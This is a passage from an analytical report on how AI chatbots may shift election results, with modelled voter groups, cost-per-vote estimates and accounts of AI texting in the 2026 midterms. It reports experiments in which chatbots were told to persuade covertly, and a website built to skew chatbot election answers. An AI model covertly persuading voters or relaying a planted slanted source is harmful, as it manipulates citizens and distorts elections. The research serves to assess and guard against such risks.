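In each case, the content is usually much shorter than a persuasive conversation. The stealth arguments in the field experiment were a sentence or two long and had little effect, so a brief AI summary might also have little effect. The comparison isn't exact, because someone who searches for a candidate's record wants the answer, whereas participants in the stealth group saw an argument about a basic income while asking about something else.

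### Questions about unfamiliar contests

Wanting an answer matters most when voters must choose between options they know nothing about. Anthropic reports that in the midterms, people were much more likely to ask Claude for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. Voters also told NPR they used chatbots for contests that get little news coverage.

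The share of Claude conversations about elections or voting was about ten times as high on Election Day as in late September. Many people apparently waited until they were about to vote, so the September figure is a poor guide to how many voters ever ask Claude about the election. A poll taken in May would also miss people who ask only once they have seen the ballot.

Being interested in politics does little to prevent this kind of ignorance. A reader who commented on *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses chatbots for county council elections and other contests that almost nobody follows. Another reader pointed out that people presumably ask about things they are unsure of, so an answer may change their preferences more than the same information would on a topic a researcher chose. This fits the Bayesian model.

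It is less clear whether low-information voters ask these questions more often than other voters do. They have more to look up, but they may be less inclined to do it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ballot has 20 contests. A well-informed voter needs help with 12 of them and has a 10% chance of asking a chatbot about each, while a less informed voter needs help with 17 and has a 6% chance. The well-informed voter would then ask about slightly more contests on average (1.2 versus 1.0).

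| | Contests the voter needs help with | Chance of asking about each | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed voter | 12 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Less informed voter | 17 | 6% | 1.0 |

The well-informed voter asks slightly more. If the less informed voter's chance of asking rose to 8%, that voter would average about 1.4 questions and ask more than the well-informed one. A small reduction in effort, such as being able to photograph a ballot instead of typing out every name, could raise the chance that much. Less informed voters also have the easier option of leaving the contest blank or following the party label where there is one.

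Last-minute questions about a ballot come only from people who are at least thinking of voting. That excludes many of the least informed citizens, but not people who turn out for a famous candidate and then find a page of unfamiliar names.

A chatbot may have little to offer that voter. When Johnson asked ChatGPT about immigration in West Virginia's Senate race, its answer gave details of the incumbent's record but included a note that it had found less material on the challenger and had avoided assuming she held standard Democratic positions. There is even less online about candidates for county office, so an answer about them may depend on one or two websites.

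Researchers could find out who asks such questions by giving voters a short knowledge quiz before the election, then asking them soon after they vote which contests they had looked up and whether they used a chatbot or read an AI summary. They could check those answers against the chat histories of participants who agreed to share them.

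## What the evidence implies for electoral risk

No study has measured turnout, exposure and susceptibility in the same voters, so nobody can yet calculate how much chatbots change an election result, or how much of that change comes from less informed people. A hypothetical electorate can still show how these factors combine and which gaps in the evidence matter most.

### Three groups of voters

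Suppose a million eligible voters fall into three equal groups by political knowledge. The inputs below are illustrative, but their pattern follows the evidence: less informed people vote less, probably get less political content from chatbots, and probably change their views more when they do get it. The example assumes that every chatbot favours the same candidate and that nobody's view drifts back before the vote.

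| | Low knowledge | Middle | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 45% | 65% | 80% |
| Exposure | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Effect on people exposed | 6 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| Votes changed | 180 | 260 | 427 |
| Share of all votes changed | 21% | 30% | 49% |

In the low group, 150,000 people vote, 3,000 of them receive political content from a chatbot, and 180 of those change their vote because of it. Across the three groups, 867 votes change out of about 633,000 cast, a net shift of 0.14 percentage points. If all 867 people would otherwise have voted for the opponent, the candidate's lead grows by twice as much, or 0.27 points.

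The low group moves three times as far as the high group but supplies only about a fifth of the shift. That is less than its share of the population (a third) and slightly less than its share of the votes cast (24%). The high group supplies almost half, because its members are four times as likely to be exposed and nearly twice as likely to vote.

The next table makes the three groups equal on one input at a time.

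| Change to the example | Net shift (points) | Low group's share of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 21% |
| Equal turnout (63%) | 0.13 | 30% |
| Equal exposure (5%) | 0.16 | 43% |
| Equal effect (3.7 points) | 0.19 | 9% |

Exposure has the largest effect on low-information citizens' share of the total shift. Equalizing exposure across groups doubles that share but hardly changes the total. Low-information citizens' exposure would only have to rise from 2% to 3.8% for their share of the shift to match their share of the population. Influence could therefore become concentrated among them even if no one became easier to persuade.

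The size of AI's effect on vote choice is the least known input to electoral risk. Surveys and voting records give at least a rough idea of turnout and overall exposure. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of 5,273 American adults said in mid-October that they were using chatbots to get election information. Estimates of the effect vary much more widely. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the effect on a hypothetical ballot ranged from 1 point for stealth persuasion to 21 for an overt conversation, with no breakdown by political knowledge.

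The estimates of effect and exposure also have to cover the same kind of content. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes political scientist Jonathan Nagler's analysis of two collections of chatbot conversations. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and people asked for facts, such as the election date, much more often than for judgments. Multiplying Van Green's 8% by the effect of a persuasive conversation would count a question about polling hours as if the chatbot had spent several minutes arguing for a candidate.

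### Fading effects and new voters

The example assumes that effects last until Election Day. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points, but only about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. If the effects in the example faded at that rate and the typical conversation took place five weeks before the vote, the shift would fall from 0.14 points to 0.05. Fading matters far less for the many questions people ask on Election Day.

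The formula also leaves out people who vote only because a chatbot persuaded them to. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, talking to a chatbot made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in the first study and 19.7 points in the second. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. The chatbots that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

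Signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, so these figures don't predict turnout. But they suggest that an experiment that measures only opinions could miss an important part of a chatbot's influence.

Suppose a chatbot persuades one in twenty of the non-voters it reaches to vote for its candidate, which is again an invented figure. At the original exposure rates, this adds 683 votes, and the low group supplies 27% of them. If every group had 5% exposure, the low group would supply half of the added votes. Persuading a non-voter adds one vote to a candidate's lead, while converting an opponent's supporter adds two.

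### Rival messages and a shared lean

In most campaigns, both sides use the same tools. If the persuasive content in the example were split evenly between two candidates, with equal effects, there would be no net shift. If 60% supported one candidate and 40% supported the other, the net shift would be a fifth of the original, or about 0.03 points.

Equal effort doesn't guarantee an even split, however, because some positions fit more easily into everyday conversation. In the field experiment, people whose chatbot was told to argue for a basic income averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for people whose chatbot was told to argue against it.

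A net shift near zero can also occur when many people change their votes. If the low and middle groups in the example heard only from one candidate's side and the high group heard only from the other's, 440 votes would move one way and 427 the other. The net shift would be 13 votes, although 867 people had changed their minds.

A single popular model that leans one way has no such opponent. The company behind it might cause the lean deliberately, but training data or online sources could also cause it without the company intending it. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. In the newspaper's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first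 relied on established voter guides from nonprofit groups, but it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

Competition between AI companies offers voters little protection if several chatbots depend on the same website. The chatbots would then err in the same direction, and a voter who compared their answers could easily take agreement as confirmation. Still, a citation doesn't prove that an answer is slanted or that it changes a vote.

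Any bias in chatbot answers would more often lie in which facts and sources they include than in outright endorsements. McQue reports that chatbots have recommended candidates, but in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez 2026), evaluators found an endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

Chatbot errors can favour one side without persuading anyone. Bode and Groome describe tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton, who found that chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote were generally accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If a wrong deadline keeps more Spanish speakers than English speakers from voting, and the two groups prefer different parties, it can change the result.

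A company that deliberately gave its chatbot a political lean would have to weigh the influence it gained against the risk of displeasing users or being detected. Velez and colleagues replayed the opening messages of 437 conversations with instructions to persuade openly, then scored the replies with a program that predicts what users like. Replies meant to persuade covertly scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones. The researchers also point out that outsiders could more easily detect a general lean to the left or right, because it would affect answers on many topics. This argument is weaker for an unintended lean, since a company can't weigh the risks of a lean it doesn't know about.

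### The argument that uninformed votes cancel out

According to an old argument in political science, people who know nothing about a contest vote more or less at random, so their votes cancel out and better-informed people decide the result. Suppose 900,000 of a million voters choose between two candidates by tossing a coin, and the other 100,000 prefer one candidate by 55% to 45%. The informed voters give their favourite a lead of 10,000. The coin-tossers typically give one candidate or the other a lead of about 950 (the square root of 900,000), so the informed voters' favourite almost always wins.

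But if a tenth of the coin-tossers consult a chatbot that leans towards the other candidate, and it changes the votes of 5.6% of them, about 5,000 votes switch and the lead disappears. The argument depends on people making mistakes independently, and one widely used source can make many people lean the same way.

The argument that uninformed votes cancel out has other weaknesses unrelated to AI. Simulations of a fully informed public suggest that a lack of knowledge favours incumbents, which shouldn't happen if uninformed people vote at random. Habit, party labels and familiar names already push many of them in the same direction. Informed voters may also have different interests from everyone else, so the result they prefer isn't necessarily the one other people would choose if they knew more.

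A chatbot can reduce an existing bias as well as add a new one. If most uninformed voters would otherwise choose the more familiar name, accurate answers about both candidates could bring their votes closer to their own views. To judge the risk, researchers would have to compare a chatbot's lean with that of whatever people would otherwise have relied on, not with a perfectly neutral source.

### Presidential races, ballot measures, local races and primaries

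Chatbots and canvassers have generally had larger effects on less familiar choices than on the choice of president. The type of contest also affects who votes and how many competing messages they hear. The next table uses invented turnout rates and effect sizes for four kinds of contest, and keeps exposure at 2%, 4% and 8% for the three knowledge groups.

| Contest | Turnout: low, middle, high | Effect in points: low, middle, high | Net shift (points) | Low group's share |
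|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 45, 65, 80% | 3, 1.5, 1 | 0.07 | 21% |
| Ballot measure on the same day | 40, 60, 75% | 10, 9, 8 | 0.44 | 10% |
| Local race on a separate day | 10, 20, 40% | 8, 7, 6 | 0.38 | 6% |
| Party primary | 10, 25, 45% | 6, 5, 4 | 0.26 | 6% |

In this table, the low-information group accounts for the smallest share of the shift in contests where the total shift is large. Even people who follow politics know little about most ballot measures and local candidates, so the effects differ less between groups. The least informed also make up a smaller part of the electorate in local races and primaries. A chatbot could therefore pose a greater risk in a county election than in a presidential one, mostly by influencing people who know a lot about politics in general.

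That conclusion depends on exposure, which probably varies across contests. If people who never discuss national politics with a chatbot ask it about unfamiliar judges on their ballot, the low-information group's share would rise.

Voters in presidential races hear the most competing messages and hold the firmest opinions. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, but few people who strongly prefer one candidate would change their vote over that. Velez and colleagues expect stealth persuasion to have even less effect in a prominent election than on the issue of a basic income. Still, if about 0.07% of voters switched candidates in a state with five million votes, those 3,400 or so votes could overturn a lead of about 6,800.

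**Ballot measures** give a chatbot a policy to explain, which can help voters but also gives it many chances to choose which facts to include. Large measures often have organised campaigns on both sides, so voters may hear elsewhere the arguments that the chatbot omits.

**Local races** may have no such competition. In a race with 20,000 votes, the shift in the table is about 75 votes, which could overturn a lead of 150. Many local races are decided by small margins, and one website may supply most of what a chatbot can find about the candidates.

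Candidates in party primaries often have similar views, so a single fact may be enough to change a voter's choice. But the canvassing evidence on primaries is too imprecise to settle this. Primary voters tend to follow politics closely, so they may ask chatbots more questions and trust unfamiliar claims less.

### The cost of a vote

Chen and colleagues offer another way to judge the risk. Their framework puts a price on exposure, since a campaign has to pay to get someone's attention and only a small fraction of the people it reaches will change their minds:

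**Cost per vote = cost of reaching one person / lasting effect per person reached**

The researchers measured the lasting effect as the 5 points that remained after five weeks, which was about the same for a chatbot conversation and a video of a teacher. To find out what it costs to start a conversation, they advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms, with and without a $1 reward, and calculated the cost of hiring people from a paid research panel.

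| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Meta | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid research panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives a nearly identical range for chatbots, $48 to $75, based on the published version of the study.

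These figures make chatbots look cheaper than advertisements because the calculation's assumptions strongly favour chatbots. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would survive outside an experiment, where people pay less attention. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The calculation uses 1% for the video but does not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the median answer, a vote won through YouTube would cost about $7, far less than one won through a chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, particularly because panel members seemed more willing to engage with it than people recruited through Meta.

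"Vote" is also a generous word for a change of opinion on tuition fees, which may not change anyone's choice of candidate.

The larger problem for a campaign is finding enough people who will talk to the chatbot. Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1 sent it two or more messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the same advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. If only 14% of the effect remained, as the experts expected for the video, the number of votes would fall to about 8,000.

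When participants were recruited without payment, running the chatbot cost $0.05 per conversation, and getting someone to start the conversation cost another $3.63. A company with a popular chatbot already has users, so it would avoid most of the recruitment cost that a campaign faces. On the researchers' assumptions, the company could win a vote for about $1 if it held an openly persuasive conversation with each user. But most users come for something else, and stealth persuasion barely moved opinions in the field experiment.

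### The case for calm

Oxford researcher Felix Simon accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments, but calls this the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing an established view is harder still. Better models don't remove the difficulty of getting attention.

In the three-group example, moving the result by a full point at the original exposure rates would require effects about seven times as large, or roughly 44, 22 and 15 points in the low, middle and high groups. Those are very large effects for a chatbot to have on real votes, and they would have to persist despite rival messages.

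Evidence from the 2026 midterms points the same way. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns experimenting with chatbots that text with voters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that contacted a million voters would get 17,000 replies and at most 3,400 long exchanges. Even a lasting 5-point shift among everyone who replied would gain the campaign 850 votes.

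Tadepalli also argues that large-scale AI persuasion should have shown up in the results. Republicans paid for about 90% of at least $187 million in AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is reasonable evidence that the advertising did not cause a swing of several points. It is weak evidence about chatbots, and polling errors of that size would hide a shift of 0.14 points.

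### The case for concern

Getting people's attention is less of an obstacle when they consult a chatbot on their own, as some do for races they know little about. As chatbot use grows, exposure can rise without any campaign paying for it.

Models are also becoming more persuasive. Chen and colleagues first tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and found them about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. A later comparison by three of the same researchers, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), presents newer models as a powerful alternative to advertisements. Tadepalli describes a June 2026 experiment in which models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

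*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases. If 8% of voters had conversations that moved them 10 points toward the same side, the overall result would shift by 0.8 points. The actual shift should be well below that, because not everyone is an opposition voter and most people ask chatbots for facts, but many elections are decided by less than 0.8 points.

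Hause Lin, who led the election experiments in three countries, warns in a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, that covert manipulation could reverse narrow results. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* makes a similar point about the small group of people who seek election information from AI. That group is larger than many winning margins, but its size alone doesn't make it decisive. If 15% of voters consult a chatbot, their votes have to move by a net 6.7 points to shift the result by one point.

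In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is unlikely to have much influence on election results soon but could steadily erode trust in institutions. The vote-shift formula does not measure that harm.

For prominent general elections, the case for calm is currently stronger than the case for concern. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar view of AI persuasion in general, but stresses that it is hard to know what current systems can do. The case for concern is strongest for a close local race or ballot measure in which several popular chatbots draw on the same slanted source. Voters there would see few competing messages, and nobody would have to pay to get their attention.

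### What a risk assessment should report

Even a perfectly measured average effect can mislead, and it can't show whose votes changed. In the original example, the effect averages 3.7 points across the three groups and exposure averages 4.7%. Multiplying them gives a shift of 0.17 points, a quarter more than the true 0.14, because the effect is smallest among the people exposed most.

Velez and colleagues recommend that evaluations measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. An assessment of electoral risk should report that figure separately for people with low, middle and high political knowledge, along with each group's turnout and the content's effect on its members. Each estimate needs a margin of error. If the exposure and effect in the example could each be anywhere from half to twice the assumed value, the shift could range from 0.03 to 0.55 points.

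An assessment should also state the following:

- how much of the effect remains when people vote, and how close to the election they used the chatbot
- how many votes move in each direction, as well as the difference between them
- whether different models make the same errors or rely on the same sources
- whether the chatbot changes who votes, preferably from official turnout records
- which kind of contest the estimate applies to, and how large a lead the shift could overturn

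Researchers could collect most of this data by following one group of voters through an election with a knowledge quiz, shared chat histories and official turnout records. To estimate the effect, they would also need to assign participants at random, for example to a chatbot with balanced sources or one with its usual sources. Even a large study might not detect a shift of a tenth of a percentage point, but it could show whether less informed voters see half as much political content as other people or twice as much.

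## Whether the less informed can be targeted

A campaign can choose whom to contact instead of waiting for voters to consult a chatbot. If people who know little about politics change their minds more easily, it might want to focus on them. To win votes that way, it has to find these people, hold their attention and get them to vote.

### Choosing the audience and changing the message

Targeting means choosing which people receive a message, and tailoring means changing the message to suit the recipient. People often call both microtargeting, but targeting is useful when some voters respond more than others to the same message, while tailoring is useful when different voters respond best to different messages.

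Suppose a campaign for the tram line has two arguments, and half the residents are less informed. The table shows how many points each argument adds to support.

| Argument | Less informed | Well informed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper travel | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Cleaner air | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |

Cheaper travel is the better argument for both groups, so tailoring gains nothing. But if the campaign can afford to contact only half of the residents, choosing the less informed half raises the average effect from 5 points to 8. If s is the less informed share of the population, and e_L and e_H are the effects on less informed and well-informed people, then:

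**Gain from targeting, per person contacted = (1 − s) × (e_L − e_H)**

A campaign gains from choosing whom to contact only if it has to leave some people out. AI reduces that gain by making conversations cheaper. A campaign that can text every voter loses support by skipping anyone, unless the message would make that person less likely to support it.

Tailoring messages to less informed people would help only if they also needed a different message, which doesn't follow from their being easier to persuade. They plausibly do, since they may need more background, as the less aware Republicans in Pennsylvania did.

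### Finding people who know little about politics

American campaigns usually start from the voter file, a list of registered voters that records which elections each person voted in. The file doesn't record how much people know about politics, so a campaign has to infer that from other information.

Voting history is a weak guide to who is less informed. Delli Carpini and Keeter found a correlation of .43 between political knowledge and participation. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 64% of the less active half are also in the less knowledgeable half, compared with 50% of a random selection. Targeting by voting history also selects the people least likely to vote.

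Campaigns can add scores that data companies estimate for each voter. Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, used such scores in the clearest known case of selecting people by political knowledge, a 2020 advertising programme studied by Aggarwal and colleagues. Acronym aimed its advertisements at people with middling scores for both Trump support and likelihood of voting. In July 2020, it excluded voters with above-median political knowledge.

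Acronym set out to select voters by political knowledge, but its rule selected largely by education. The rule kept anyone who scored in the lower half for either attention to politics or likelihood of having a college degree. If those two scores were unrelated, it would exclude only a quarter of voters. It would also keep people who followed politics closely, as long as their college score was low. Everyone in the researchers' final sample had a low college score, so nearly all of them probably qualified whether or not they followed politics.

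A campaign can learn from a chatbot conversation what a person doesn't know, which voter files don't record. Someone who asks what a state supreme court does, for example, has revealed a gap in their knowledge. But the campaign learns this only after the person has replied, which is too late to help it decide whom to contact. It can still use the information to shape the rest of the conversation and any later messages.

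### Getting a reply and a vote

In the next example, a campaign sends 100,000 texts. Among recipients, 4% of the less informed and 8% of the well informed talk with its chatbot. The conversation changes the minds of 6% of the less informed people who have it and 2% of the well informed. Turnout is 45% among the less informed and 80% among the well informed. The 4% and 8% reply rates are invented, and the other figures come from the earlier example of a million voters.

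| Who receives the texts | Conversations | Minds changed | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only less informed people | 4,000 | 240 | 108 |
| A random half-and-half mix | 6,000 | 200 | 118 |
| Only well-informed people | 8,000 | 160 | 128 |

If a campaign could identify less informed people perfectly, texting only them would change the most minds, despite their lower reply rate. It would also change the fewest votes, because over half of the people it persuaded would not vote. With a list that is only 64% accurate, the campaign would change 211 minds, barely more than with random texting, and 115 votes.

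At these turnout rates, a chatbot has to shift less informed people 1.8 times as far as well-informed people to gain as many votes per conversation. In a local race where turnout is 10% among the less informed and 40% among the well-informed, it has to shift them four times as far. Targeting the less informed therefore makes least sense in some of the contests where chatbots are likely to be most persuasive.

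A campaign could avoid much of this problem by choosing less informed people who vote regularly. If their turnout were 80% and they responded like other less informed people, the 240 changed minds would produce 192 votes, more than any option in the table. Voting records would then be at least as useful as any measure of knowledge. But regular voters may have firmer party loyalties, which would make them harder to persuade.

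The alternative is to persuade less informed people to vote, but Acronym's advertising had no detectable effect on average turnout. Facebook could match only about 60% of the intended audience to accounts, and the people it matched received an average of 754 advertisements, at a cost of $4.46 per person. Only about 1% of the promoted news stories led to a click.

The advertising may still have changed who voted. Aggarwal and colleagues estimate that it raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was narrowly statistically significant. Even if these estimates are right, a campaign would have to identify people by their politics, rather than their knowledge, to make use of the effects.

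### Experiments on tailored messages

*Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) reports that research on whether persuasive targeting works is scarce and scattered. Experiments described as tests of microtargeting mostly give everyone a message and vary its content, so they test tailoring rather than targeting.

MIT News' *Study* describes a large test without AI that Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues published in 2023. They first showed more than 23,000 Americans advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income and recorded which ones persuaded whom. In the second phase, which had more than 5,000 participants, a computer model used those results to choose an advertisement for each person in a new group. Other people saw a random advertisement or the one that had worked best overall.

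Matching the advertisement to one trait, such as party loyalty, made it up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Matching on more traits, up to four, added nothing. The advantage depended heavily on the issue. On immigration, the matched advertisements were more than twice as persuasive as the single best one, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. But in another experiment, which chose a different issue for each person, matching did no better than showing everyone one well-tested advertisement.

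Language models remove much of the work of tailoring messages, because they can write a new one for each person. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four issues. Some participants read a message tailored to their own traits, such as age, education and party. Others read a message tailored to the wrong traits, an untailored message or no persuasive message. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinions.

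| Issue | Tailored correctly | Tailored to the wrong traits | Untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, correctly tailored messages were no more persuasive than untailored ones. Their estimated effect was lower, though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong tailoring halved the effect, so a campaign with poor data could gain less support by tailoring its messages than by leaving them untailored. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes that put people off.

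They also compared groups and found no differences by education or political engagement. This is more direct evidence on whether less informed people make good targets, although the earlier cautions about substitutes for knowledge and subgroup comparisons apply.

A more favourable result for tailoring comes from Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*. They studied openness to experience, a personality trait that includes an interest in new ideas. British participants rated ten political advertisements for persuasiveness, and the researchers calculated how poorly each advertisement suited each person:

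**Mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(advertisement's openness)|**

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below average, and an advertisement's openness is a computer model's estimate of how much its text appeals to open people. Each extra unit of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 to 0.08 for real Facebook advertisements and by 0.03 for advertisements rewritten by ChatGPT. For advertisements rewritten by the older GPT-3, the effect was too small to be statistically significant.

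Simchon and colleagues calculate that a better personality match could persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. But they count people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement crosses the middle of a five-point scale, and someone can find an advertisement well made and still disagree with it. In a follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that matched advertisements kept an advantage even when people saw a warning.

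Later experiments found little or no gain from personalising messages. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, most AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no evidence that customised messages did better than a single generic one. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using personal information, including training models on conversations labelled with people's traits. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point, compared with 2.29 points from telling the chatbot to supply facts.

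The chatbots without personal information could still adapt to what people wrote, so the 0.43 points measure what personal information adds to a conversation. Tailoring a fixed message would probably have a larger effect, if the message suited its reader well.

These results don't show that targeting gains little. In the tram example, targeting gains 3 points per person contacted even though tailoring gains nothing. A tailoring experiment compares messages within the same audience, so it can show no advantage even when one part of that audience moves four times as far as another. To measure the gain from targeting, researchers would have to give the same message to people with different levels of knowledge and then track their voting. The experiments also tailored messages mainly to demographic traits, politics or personality. Explaining the basics to someone who doesn't know them is a different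 kind of tailoring, and it could work better.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI in political conversations they started with voters in 2026, mostly by text message. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, which sells such a service, advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, its co-founder Andrew Missey contrasts this with the usual block of information followed by a link.

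By July, Convos had worked with about 50 campaigns that year, up from 10 the year before. Republicans seem to have adopted AI faster than Democrats. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that one Republican operative expected AI agents to phone voters as well. Some users were reluctant. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used chatbots to text voters because he wanted people to feel heard.

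The best-documented case is Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. A group called Defend Our Courts worked with Convos to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received texts and just over 10,000 replied. Taylor won easily, but Defend Our Courts had no comparison group to show whether the texts helped.

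That reply rate is about 0.9%. NPR reports a higher range for the industry, 5% to 10%, and says a tenth to a fifth of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. But Vector Political, another AI texting company, told NPR it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a rate of about 1%. The higher range may include people who reply only to ask the campaign to stop. At Wisconsin's rate, random texting in the earlier example would change about 18 votes instead of 118.

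Defend Our Courts targeted people it had identified as undecided, not people who knew little about politics. The two groups overlap, but in a court race many well-informed people may be undecided too. Joe Bachman, who cofounded Defend Our Courts, says that less than two months before the election, most residents still didn't know whom to vote for.

None of these reports describes a 2026 campaign that selected people by political knowledge. That is weak evidence that nobody did, because candidates don't want to share their "secret sauce", as Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told NPR. Campaigns may also select less informed people unintentionally when they target undecided voters or people without degrees.

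### Exploiting ignorance or reducing it

Privacy International, an advocacy group, calls modern political use of personal data highly invasive and warns that campaigns can use it to sway people or discourage them from voting. Simchon and colleagues worry about automated messages that exploit each person's vulnerabilities, which could include knowing little about politics. Voters who have never seen their own profiling scores can't correct or object to them.

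Supporters of AI texting describe it as a service to voters. Bachman says the Wisconsin chatbot invited voters to a conversation and tried to "give them the information that they need, to educate them". Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, compares it to an ideal volunteer who answers any question within 30 seconds, in any language. Campaigns have few volunteers and tend to use them to reach likely supporters and regular voters, so a cheap chatbot could reach people whom campaigns seldom contact.

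Both descriptions fit Acronym's programme. Many of its advertisements were links to articles from established news organisations, shown in the original outlet's format. People who rarely read the news might otherwise have missed this information. But Acronym wanted Trump to lose, and it chose every article. It also tried to exclude knowledgeable voters, who were the most likely to notice what the selection omitted.

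The Wisconsin chatbot raises a similar problem. Carroll says it relied only on material from Defend Our Courts. That should reduce the risk of invented claims, but it also means voters heard only one side's case. Dietram Scheufele, who studies communication at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, calls such chatbots a "slippery slope" because they can spread misinformation at scale and respond in real time. Opponents also can't see a private text conversation, so they can't answer misleading claims made in it.

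Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, shares these doubts. He told NPR he doesn't think it is ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters at all, though he thinks a disclaimer makes it much better. He argues that political texting began as a way for people to talk with each other. Peerly sells a rival service, so he has a commercial reason to object, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

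Selecting people by knowledge isn't wrong in itself. Few people would object if an election office did something similar by sending a plain guide to residents who had never voted. Targeting is more objectionable when the message works only because the recipient doesn't know the other side's reply. In the earlier example of one-sided and balanced conversations, less informed people moved 16 points towards the tram, and 10 of those points came from hearing only one side. A campaign that targets them has no incentive to include the arguments that would remove those 10 points.

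The claim to serve neglected voters also conflicts with what wins elections. For a campaign that considers turnout, the best targets are less informed people who already vote regularly. It has most reason to skip the people who know least and seldom vote, even though they might benefit most from a patient explanation.

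## Which safeguards fit the evidence

A safeguard against AI persuasion can cover everyone, like a warning on every chatbot, or only people who know little about politics, like a free lesson for people with low quiz scores. Less informed people probably change their views more in a conversation, which seems a good reason to protect them in particular, but they also seem to have fewer political conversations with chatbots, and they vote less. In the earlier example of a million voters, chatbots changed 867 votes, 180 of them in the low-knowledge group. Weakening persuasion by a quarter for everyone would prevent 217 of those changes, more than the 180 prevented by protecting the low-knowledge group completely.

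Most safeguards that researchers have tested and companies have adopted cover everyone. How well they protect less informed people depends largely on how much they require a user to know or do.

### Warnings and labels

DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned 2,144 Americans to see one of three messages or a blank screen before a short conversation with ChatGPT. One message said that AI systems can be biased and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". Another said that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed. The third and strongest message added true details about the donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

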